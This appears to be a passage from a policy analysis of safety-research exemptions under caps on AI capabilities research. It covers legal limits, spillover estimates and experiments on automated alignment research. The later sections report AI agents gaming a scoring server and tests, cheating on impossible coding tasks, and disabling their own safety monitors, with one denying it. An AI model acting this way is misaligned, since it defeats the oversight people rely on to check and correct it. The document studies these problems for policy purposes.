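The two definitions can disagree in the opposite direction about interpretability. A study of how a model represents falsehoods is a good candidate for a narrow safety activity, even if it is slightly useful for capabilities. Under Dean and Larsen's strictest wording, that slight use is enough to count the study as capabilities research. The definitions would agree again if the team used its findings to choose better training data, because the work would then be an experiment to improve capabilities.

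Training a model to follow human preferences counts as capabilities research under both definitions. People compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model much more useful to customers. The training shapes the model's behaviour on almost every task, so it is hardly narrow, though a company could try to claim both of Westover and Sheffield's exclusions for it, as safety work and as product development. Training a model only to refuse requests for help with weapons would be exempt under either definition.

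Methods for supervising stronger models are a more difficult case, because a method like the one Anthropic's agents found could make a model both easier to control and more useful. Dean and Larsen expressly include work with both effects. Westover and Sheffield's definition is more open to dispute, because a small experiment on one kind of supervision might count as narrow, although a programme to use the method in training a company's main models would not.

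Whether a dangerous-capability test advances capabilities depends largely on how it is used afterwards. Suppose evaluators write 500 difficult problems to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and software scores the answers. Running the model on these problems doesn't change it, but training it on them could teach it the skill. Dean and Larsen list evaluations among the internal uses of models and divide those uses by their effect on capabilities, so calling something an evaluation would not be enough to exempt it. Fine-tuning a model to bring out a hidden ability is harder to classify, because the company briefly has a more capable model. Even if the company had to delete the improved copy, it could reuse the training data, so a rule would need to forbid that too.

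Monitoring raises a similar distinction between running a tool and building it. Teaching a monitor to recognise attempts to delete logs looks like narrow safety work, but greatly improving its general understanding of code would be capabilities research, since the same improvement would help an agent write code. A reliable monitor also has an indirect effect, because it lets a company trust more agents with more research. If indirect effects counted, any safety measure that made AI more usable would be capabilities research, and the exemption would cover nothing. A rule based on effects therefore needs to count only direct improvements to models or to the methods for making them.

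Building an automated safety researcher is capabilities research under both definitions if it involves training a more capable model, because the same agent could work on capabilities. Using an existing agent on an exempt project would be exempt. Writing better instructions and software for an existing agent falls between these cases. This work takes little computing power but can make the agent a much stronger researcher. Both definitions are meant for limits on computing power, so neither would restrict this work much, even if it counted as capabilities research.

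An exemption based on either definition would cover most testing and monitoring and much interpretability research, but it would still cap some of the methods people most hope will keep stronger models under control. In practice, this is closer to exempting a list of named activities than to exempting safety research. Anyone who wants agents to solve alignment during a slowdown would need a looser definition, and would have to accept more capabilities progress as a result.

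### Who settles a dispute, and how quickly

Neither definition can settle every case in advance, so someone has to decide the rest. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the company classifies its own work and an outside auditor checks the result. The published report would describe any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and include an estimated error rate. This is enough for a disclosure, where readers can accept some uncertainty. Under a legal cap, however, the company needs to know whether it may run a project, and fining it requires a definite finding that it broke the rule.

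Auditors who could make such findings may soon be in place. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company measures where its computing power goes and gives a first snapshot. Anthropic plans to admit embedded auditors from several organisations and have them monitor figures like these. Using several organisations makes it less likely that one friendly auditor will approve everything. But the auditors may disagree, so a government using them to enforce a cap would have to specify whose view prevails.

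Rulings on disputed projects would have to be fast because agents work quickly. Ten agents working in parallel could complete the 800 hours of work in Anthropic's supervision experiment in less than three and a half days, so a ruling that took two months would arrive long after the research was over. There could also be many disputes. If a company started 2,000 projects a month and 5% were disputed, a panel that spent half a day on each would need 50 working days to decide one month's cases.

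A regulator could make fewer rulings by classifying types of project instead of individual ones and by ignoring projects below a certain amount of computing power. It would also need a default for disputed projects until it rules. Treating them as capabilities research would fit Westover and Sheffield's preference, and it would not necessarily stop them, since a company could run them within its ordinary allowance. Urgent security work and monitoring would need to be exempt by default, because an agent may do damage while the company waits for permission to monitor it.

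In *AI 2040: Plan A*, nobody has agreed on a procedure for settling a dispute over continual learning (models that keep learning while they work), so the two presidents settle it by bargaining. The American regulators want a ban because companies judge a model's safety by studying it before release, and a model that later picks up new abilities would undermine that judgement. In general, *Plan A* predicts that countries will ban whatever a majority of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

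A critical review of *AI 2040* objects that an agreement is supposed to leave less room for this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system, for example, is meant to produce different outcomes from a plain contest of strength. The reviewer suspects that the plan's lack of such a procedure is no accident, since any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. One of the plan's authors replies that they debated how much structure to impose and still think countries should handle such disputes case by case.

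Under a national safety exemption, the government could appoint a panel to make the final decision, but the same kind of dispute could still arise. Continual learning is clearly capabilities research under both November definitions. But a safety team might want to study whether a model's values change as it learns, which would require building a model that learns continually. The purpose would be safety, but the main by-product could be what the American regulators in the scenario wanted to ban. If the law didn't specify who decides, the outcome would depend on which company had the most influence.

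Auditors may judge poorly even when the procedure is clear. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) discusses a different kind of regulation, which requires a company to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He expects the arguments to be complicated and the auditors to judge them without clear principles. Dangerous development could then go ahead with official approval if there is strong pressure to continue. His objection applies with some force to an expected-effect test, because auditors would also be assessing a company's complicated argument about something nobody can measure. It applies less to rules based on visible activities, which helps explain the approach he and Sheffield take.

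### Constitutional limits in the United States

A safety exemption requires sorting research into kinds. American law distinguishes this from classifying research, which means making it secret. Mark and Scher are concerned with secrecy. They compare requiring government approval before a company trains or releases certain models with letting the government classify dangerous AI research as it does nuclear research.

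They expect the First Amendment to be a serious obstacle to secrecy. It protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. An order not to publish would be what they call a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. That would be very hard to prove for a paper on a slightly better training method.

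Whether code counts as speech is less settled. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a government licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal district court agreed that the licence requirement restrained his speech. By Mark and Scher's account, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine rather than people. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind later courts. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the model weights.

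An autonomy cap should be easier to defend in court than a secrecy requirement, because it limits how a company uses agents and chips but leaves its researchers free to write what they like. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept government approval of models even if AI development counts as speech, and a cap is more like approval than secrecy. A safety exemption complicates the defence because a company could argue that the law favours research on one subject over research on another, and American courts are especially wary of laws that treat speech differently according to its subject. The government could defend the exemption more easily if it depended on what a computing job did, such as whether it trained a more capable model, rather than on the ideas the researchers were exploring.

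Designs that rely on publication would face a separate challenge, because the First Amendment can also limit the government's power to make people speak. Conditions on a voluntary exemption might be easier to defend than an order to publish, since a company could keep its research private by doing it within the ordinary cap. If auditors also sent dangerous findings only to a few companies and forbade anyone to publish them, the law on prior restraint would again apply in full.

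Administrative law affects how quickly the government could change the definition. Mark and Scher expect that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could regulate AI research this way, because courts want clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. They offer the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts sensitive nuclear research, as a precedent for classifying AI research. They also warn that an agency's usual rulemaking procedure may be too slow for AI. If amending the list of exempt activities took a year, several generations of models could come out in the meantime. Congress could put the broad definition of capabilities research in the law and let the agency add or remove exemptions through a faster procedure.

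Withdrawing an exemption could raise due process problems, because the Constitution requires the government to follow fair procedures before taking away something a person or company is entitled to. Mark and Scher consider such problems negligible for a system of approvals, as long as regulators state clearly what a company is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. An agency could do this most simply by granting a safety exemption for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and saying at the outset that it may decline to renew the exemption if the research turns out to advance capabilities.

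## How much safety research also advances capabilities

Even if every company labelled its work honestly, a safety exemption could weaken a cap, because safety research sometimes makes models more capable. How much it weakens the cap depends on how much safety research companies do and on the spillover rate. A rate of one fifth means that five units of computing power used for safety research advance capabilities as much as one unit used for capabilities research.

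### A spillover rate of one fifth

In the AI Futures Project's August example, safety research advances capabilities one fifth as much as the same amount of capabilities research. A company that uses 5% of its computing power for capabilities research and 25% for safety research gets spillover worth another 5%, so its effective capabilities effort is 10%, twice what the rule appears to allow. A rule that reserved 90% of computing power for customers and left the other 10% for capabilities research would have the same effect on capabilities.

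If a company uses a share *c* of its computing power for capabilities research and a share *s* for safety research, and the spillover rate is *q*, its effective capabilities effort is *c* + *q* × *s*. Spillover therefore matters most when safety research is large compared with capabilities research, and at present safety research is comparatively small. Gan cites Anthropic's rough estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. If the other 94% went to capabilities, a spillover rate of one fifth would have added only about 1.3% to its capabilities effort.

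Under a strict cap with a safety exemption, safety research can become much larger than capabilities research, so even a low spillover rate matters. In the AI Futures Project's example, safety research is five times as large, and the spillover rate would have to be below 2% to add less than a tenth to the capabilities effort. This weakens an argument often made for dual-use safety research, that its researchers can't contribute much to overall progress because they are few and aren't trying to make models more capable. Accidental discoveries also matter more under a cap. If a safety team finds a faster way to train models today, a capabilities team might well have found it a few months later anyway, but it might not have with a tenth of its current computing power.

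An exemption is still beneficial when safety research also advances capabilities. In the earlier example, a company made ten units of progress a month in both capabilities and safety, a uniform cap cut each to seven, and a dangerous capability was 100 units away. Now suppose each unit of safety progress also adds 0.2 units of capabilities progress. Under the uniform cap, the company reaches the dangerous capability after 11.9 months with 83 units of safety knowledge. If the cap exempts safety research, the company gets there about 24 days sooner, after 11.1 months, but with 111 units of safety knowledge, a third more.

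At a spillover rate of one, the company would arrive after 5.9 months instead of 7.1, with 59 units instead of 50. In this example, the exemption always leaves the company with more safety knowledge, but it takes away more time as the rate rises. Someone who wants a cap mainly to give governments and the public time to prepare should therefore worry more about spillover than someone who wants it mainly to help alignment research.

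### Preference training

The best-known case of spillover is training on human preferences. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so they often failed to do what the user wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team set out to correct this. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked answers that models had produced. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to push GPT-3 towards answers that the second model scored highly.

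The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The alignment team achieved its goal and also made a small model more useful than one over 100 times its size.

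That doesn't mean preference training improved the model as much as a hundredfold increase in scale would have. The contractors were judging answers to the kinds of request OpenAI's customers sent, and a model that follows instructions better is not necessarily better at AI research. Preference training made the model worse on some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, and they greatly reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the preference training.

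Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the effect of preference training depended on the size of the model. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before without worked examples, and equally well with them. Preference training also made models already fine-tuned on code better at programming.

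A regulator who had measured spillover only on small models would have concluded that preference training reduced capabilities. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment work on small models alone can lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones. Companies and auditors will be tempted to test for spillover on small models because it takes less compute, so they should at least check whether the result changes with model size.

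The same method can also advance capabilities more in one use than in another. Bai and colleagues collected one set of preferences about which answers were more helpful and another about which were more harmful. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted so much that a model trained to judge one did worse than chance at judging the other. The helpfulness data presumably produced most of the gain in usefulness, so a rule could reasonably treat harmlessness training more leniently.

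People still dispute how much preference training sped up AI overall. Companies could have gotten much of the same improvement by fine-tuning models on good example conversations, and someone would probably have developed preference training eventually. But OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, whose success set off a race among much larger companies. Comparing a model before and after preference training would not measure this effect, because it came from investment and attention.

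### Safety benchmarks that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether benchmarks from many kinds of safety research measure anything different from general capability. If they don't, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They calculated each model's capability score using the weighted combination of tests that best captured the differences between the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the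 other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
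| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loan approvals | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the general capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. On others, including those for sycophancy and weapons knowledge, more capable models did worse.

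Sometimes the result depended on how researchers scored the same property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with the models' accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

Automated research agents do best when they have a score to aim for, so the choice of score could affect how much an honestly labelled safety project advances capabilities. Agents told to improve a model's Brier score could succeed by making the model more accurate in general, but more accuracy alone would help much less if they were told to reduce calibration error.

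Ren and colleagues showed that more capable models do better on some safety benchmarks, but they did not measure spillover, meaning whether research aimed at those benchmarks makes models more capable. A larger model may know more about ethics, for example, but teaching a small model about ethics might do nothing for its mathematics. A low correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities doesn't guarantee low spillover either, since researchers working on resistance to jailbreaks could stumble on a more efficient way to train models. The study also leaves out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks, and covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

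A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability shows that a company could raise its safety score through capabilities research alone, so a better score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a project deserves an exemption. Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability. Older tests of whether misleading text could fool a model mostly tracked capability closely, while jailbreak tests did not, although people defend research on both with similar arguments.

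### Few direct measurements

Few studies, even in 2025 and 2026, appear to measure directly how much each type of safety research advances capabilities. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) lists a related question for future research, which is how often work that reduces hallucination (stating false things as fact) also improves abilities that would help a model scheme against its overseers.

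A general capability score might not reveal some of the capability gains from safety research. Companies already work hard to improve coding and mathematics, so safety research is unlikely to add much there. They have less reason to train models to find weaknesses in the monitors that watch them. A safety team that did this to test its monitors could greatly improve a dangerous skill while barely changing the model's overall score.

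For safety methods that change how a company trains its models, an auditor could estimate spillover with a paired experiment. The company would train two copies of a model with the same computing power, one with the safety method and one without, and compare their capabilities. If the safety project used 500 units of computing power, and the capability gain matched what 100 units spent on capabilities research would normally produce, the spillover rate would be one fifth. The experiment wouldn't work as well for interpretability, where the main effect might be an idea that another team uses a year later.

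### Spillover in Gan's model

Without good measurements, a regulator may have to set rules before knowing the spillover rate. Gan's November 2026 paper estimates what that ignorance costs. In the model, a company running at full speed uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If it changes these shares, its speed of capabilities research at a given date and level of capability, compared with full speed, is

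√[(*c* + *q* × *s*) / (0.50 + *q* × 0.05)]

The square root represents diminishing returns. With the AI Futures Project's shares of 5% for capabilities and 25% for safety, research would run at about 32% of full speed without spillover and 44% with a spillover rate of one fifth. That spillover doubles the company's effective effort but makes research only about 40% faster.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *K*, that reduces every later risk:

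risk = (risk without safety knowledge) × *e*^(−*K*)

Each increase of about 0.69 in *K* halves the remaining risk. Half of the learning at the normal safety share needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns from the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising that share from 5% to 10% speeds up total learning by only about a fifth.

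Gan then considers 13 safety technologies, or sets of assumptions about how safety research works. One is the baseline, nine change a single feature of it, and three combine several changes. They differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results still apply to stronger models, and whether it benefits from the growth in computing power. Some also allow for danger continuing after AI surpasses top human experts. Three of the 13 include spillover, always at a rate of one fifth.

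The regulator has to set the company's shares of computing power without knowing which of the 13 technologies is the true one. Gan judges each rule by its regret, which is how much higher it makes the probability of catastrophe than the best rule the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge. For example, one rule gives capabilities research 50% of computing power and safety research 14.5%. If the only change from the baseline is spillover, this rule leaves a 58.7% chance of catastrophe and the best rule for that case leaves 53.2%, so the regret is about 5.4 percentage points. Gan looks for the rule whose largest regret across all 13 technologies is smallest.

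For the ten technologies without spillover, the chosen rule's regret is at most 0.28 points in the main version of the model. It stays below 1.2 points in 12 variants where Gan changes other assumptions, such as how quickly AI would advance at full speed. With spillover, regret is between 7.2 and 10.7 points in all 12 variants. In the main version, the largest regret is between 4.8 and 8.4 points, depending on how much service customers may lose and how much computing power they can use later.

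Gan also calculates that finding out whether spillover exists would reduce the largest regret under the rule above from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all. On these numbers, a regulator that can fund only one research programme should measure spillover.

However, most of this regret is a missed opportunity rather than harm caused by spillover. Under the same rule, spillover raises the chance of catastrophe by only 0.6 points, from 58.1% to 58.7%. Spillover also brings better models to customers sooner, which partly makes up for the computing power they lose to safety research. A regulator who knew this could move more computing power into safety without exceeding the limit on customers' losses. A regulator who mainly wanted to slow capabilities down would not see faster progress as allowing that shift.

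The results also depend on an assumed spillover rate and an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan tests only one positive spillover rate and applies it to all safety research. When safety research is both unproductive and hard to apply to stronger models, the regret from spillover falls to about 0.2 points, because the chance of catastrophe is around 98% whatever the regulator does. So knowing about spillover is useful only if safety research works reasonably well.

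### Discounting by type of research

The evidence supports a rough ranking of safety research by how much it advances capabilities, but not precise rates. Running safety tests and monitors probably advances capabilities least, because it doesn't change the model. Training models to refuse dangerous requests, resist jailbreaks or stop flattering users probably also contributes little, since more capable models don't automatically do better at these things. Training models to be helpful, reducing their factual errors and developing ways to supervise stronger models probably advance capabilities most.

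Interpretability research is hard to classify as safety or capabilities work because its effects depend so much on how a company uses the findings. The same is true of teaching models to reason better about philosophy so that they can help with alignment. Better reasoning about questions with no clear answer might help a model invent new training methods. But skill in moral philosophy may have little to do with designing neural networks, and a dataset of philosophical arguments could be much less useful for capabilities than a new training technique.

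A partial exemption could reflect these differences by counting a fraction of each kind of safety research towards the cap. Suppose a company may use 10% of its computing power for capabilities research, and the regulator sets these rates, invented here for illustration:

| Safety research | Share of computing power | Spillover rate | Counts towards the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and monitors | 15% | 0.02 | 0.3% |
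| Interpretability | 5% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Supervising stronger models | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5% |

The safety research uses 3.3 percentage points of the 10% allowance, leaving 6.7 points for capabilities research. Under a full exemption, the company could use the whole 10% for capabilities, and its effective effort would be 13.3%.

A cap on autonomous tasks could work the same way. In the earlier example of a company with 900 capabilities tasks and 100 safety tasks, a 30% cap with a full exemption allowed 270 autonomous capabilities tasks. If each autonomous safety task counted as a fifth of a capabilities task, 100 of them would use 20 of those 270 places and leave 250 for capabilities tasks. Unlike a separate 60% cap on safety tasks, this rule would not guarantee that people directed any of the safety research. A regulator worried about both spillover and supervision would need both rules.

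Errors in the spillover rates become more serious as safety research grows. If a company uses 25% of its computing power for safety and the regulator assumes a spillover rate of 0.2 when the true rate is 0.3, the company's effective capabilities effort is 2.5 percentage points higher than the regulator thinks. That is half the capabilities allowance in the AI Futures Project's example. The regulator could start with high rates for dual-use research and lower them when paired experiments on large models justified it.

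Average rates would still understate how much the rare project advances capabilities when it turns out to be as useful as preference training, so the regulator would also need the power to cut a company's later allowance for capabilities research.

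## Whether automated safety research is good enough to justify an exemption

Spillover is worth accepting only if AI agents do safety research well and people can tell which of the agents' results are sound. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. In the experiment mentioned earlier, reported in April in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents a small version of this problem. A weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that made the stronger model perform as well as possible. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The weak model had half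 a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, both tiny by current standards.

The score is:

(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. The researchers' best score of 23% then means the strong model is right 64.6% of the time, and the agents' 97% means 79.4%. IFP misreads the agents' result as a "97% performance improvement", but in this example the strong model ends up about a third more accurate than the weak model.

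Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in separate sandboxes, shared their findings on a forum, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, and let it decide the rest. The work took five days and cost about $22 per agent-hour.

The conditions of the comparison favored the agents. The two researchers spent their seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could start from the researchers' code and invent new methods, and they had several times as many working hours. The agents were also given starting directions. Without these directions, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people.

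The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained the same model many times with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

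Because the agents could submit without limit, they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. The methods' results on other tasks are therefore better evidence than the 97%. The best method scored 94% on maths and 47% on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 75% on maths but made coding results worse.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 78% in the original task. The method that scored 97% may or may not work better at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the tested method badly, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

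Anthropic chose the problem because it was unusually easy to automate, with one objective measure of success. It says the result doesn't show that today's models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested newer agents on a wider range of problems. It covered ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattering users, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document, and exploiting a flawed score instead of doing the task. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, repeatedly training a small model for about half an hour and testing it on three to five benchmarks. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge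 or ability to follow instructions.

The agents' best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting a flawed score) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the models also improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to aim for, the improvement did not carry over to others. Much of the success therefore depended on people choosing several good benchmarks beforehand.

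The agents also beat 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they point out that an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

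Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their final scores. When agents have a good score to aim for, they can reach a good method from many starting points. They have no such score when they are deciding what a benchmark should measure, so this result doesn't show that safety research no longer needs human direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that help create benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas.

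Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72%. This is the closest result yet to what supporters of an exemption hope for, because a weaker model improved the alignment of a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on the same audit that was used to measure its success, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

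A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the 39 reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none produced a method that the researchers reported. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents' habit of writing their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating but warns that it might not do so with future models. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that current agents did not do well enough on its test of finding where cheating had occurred in a piece of research, so the true rate could be higher than 2.4%.

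A later version of the August paper has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Well-characterised failures are those that somebody has already built a test for. A failure that first appears in a stronger model has no such test, so the agents would have no target to work towards.

### Results that nobody can safely check by trial

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, argues that alignment could be harder to automate because it lacks a safe test. Researchers in any field face a choice between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading. A capabilities researcher can usually get feedback that is both fairly direct and fairly safe, from benchmarks and eventually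 from customers. An alignment researcher can't release a possibly misaligned superintelligence, watch what happens and then correct the mistake.

Researchers can more safely test an alignment method on weaker models or ask experts to judge it. But a method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one, and agents that aim to impress experts may learn to produce research that only looks good. Griffin thinks the prospects for automated alignment research depend largely on finding tasks whose feedback is both direct and safe. This claim is only about feedback, and automating capabilities research could still produce a dangerous model.

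Joe Carlsmith offers a more hopeful account in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He says people can evaluate research by examining the output, for example by working through the claims in a physics textbook, or by examining the process that produced it, for example by asking who wrote and reviewed the book. Most people combine the two. A manager may be able to catch an employee's honest programming mistakes but not bugs hidden on purpose, and this is good enough if the manager has reason to trust the employee. People have less reason to trust the process when AI agents do the work, so they have to examine the output more thoroughly.

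How well they can do that depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith calls the easiest kind "number go up", because all that matters is whether a score improved. Both of Anthropic's experiments were of this kind. The next kind is what he calls normal science, in which people interpret experiments and test their interpretations with further experiments. He puts much alignment research here and thinks people have a good record of judging such work. The hardest kind is conceptual research, such as deciding whether an approach to alignment makes sense. Nobody can test the answer before relying on it, so people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

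Carlsmith would automate the experimental research first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach the same results. If they could, people might be able to get reliable alignment research from a model whose work they cannot fully judge. Carlsmith recognises that a model secretly working against its developers could spoil such experiments.

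Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less hopeful. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that sound studies can together lead to a false conclusion if they share a hidden assumption. Suppose ten studies each find a model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training and probably many blind spots.

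Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Human feedback during training could make this worse by removing the errors reviewers notice and leaving the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues think further research might not correct such errors in time, because a company could release a misaligned model before anyone found the mistake.

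### Which research will speed up first

One forecaster has tried to estimate whether AI will first make safety research or capabilities research ten times faster. The forecaster scored five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including the length of the tasks, the quality of the feedback, and whether progress depends more on labour or on computing power. The scores combine the forecaster's judgements with ratings from three AI models, and a weighted average gives each area a total. A higher total means automation should speed up that area sooner.

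| Area | Total |
|---|---|
| **Safety research (average)** | **5.21** |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 |
| Supervising stronger models | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 |
| **Capabilities research (average)** | **6.45** |
| Tools and instructions for agents | 7.35 |
| Efficient training and running of models | 7.09 |
| Creating and selecting data | 6.22 |
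| Later stages of training | 6.21 |
| Better pre-training methods | 5.37 |

The forecaster concludes that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. Pre-training is an exception because it needs so much computing power.

The forecast took about a week, and the forecaster stresses that the model is highly uncertain and sensitive to the weights. Roughly, the two averages would be equal if the weight on computing power were slightly more than doubled and the other weights stayed the same. The totals also don't measure how long the gap between the two kinds of research would last, and a gap of a few weeks would matter much less than one of two years.

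The forecaster suggests, among other things, that a company could spend a month using each new model only for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. This is in effect a waiting period with an exemption for safety research, and the wait is twice as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

### Help for the slower field

If capabilities research speeds up before safety research does, safety research seems to need an exemption. But safety research is slower to automate because it lacks clear feedback, and this also makes the automated results harder to trust, which is a reason to keep people involved.

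Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different work. Work with a clear score is the easiest for people to check, so exempting it would produce useful results without much loss of oversight. Exempting conceptual research would mostly produce more papers that nobody knows how to judge. Limiting the exemption to work with a clear score therefore gives up less than it seems to, at least until agents improve at the harder work or people get better at evaluating it.

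The harm from an undetected error matters as well. Suppose 10% of the agents' results are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those. Out of every 100 results, 90 are sound and two are wrong but pass review. The research then does more good than harm if each undetected error does less than 45 times as much harm as a sound result does good. A method for reducing flattery probably meets this condition, since users would soon notice if it failed, but a finding that a model is safe to run without monitoring might not.

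A low error rate is harder to achieve when agents can't complete a task honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Safety research also includes impossible tasks, such as fixing a failure that nobody knows how to fix. An agent that falsely reported success on one could lead people to believe the problem was solved.

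### Agents and the systems that monitor them

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing other tasks, and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that two agents did this during internal coding jobs, and that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company did not yet have a satisfying explanation and could not tell whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

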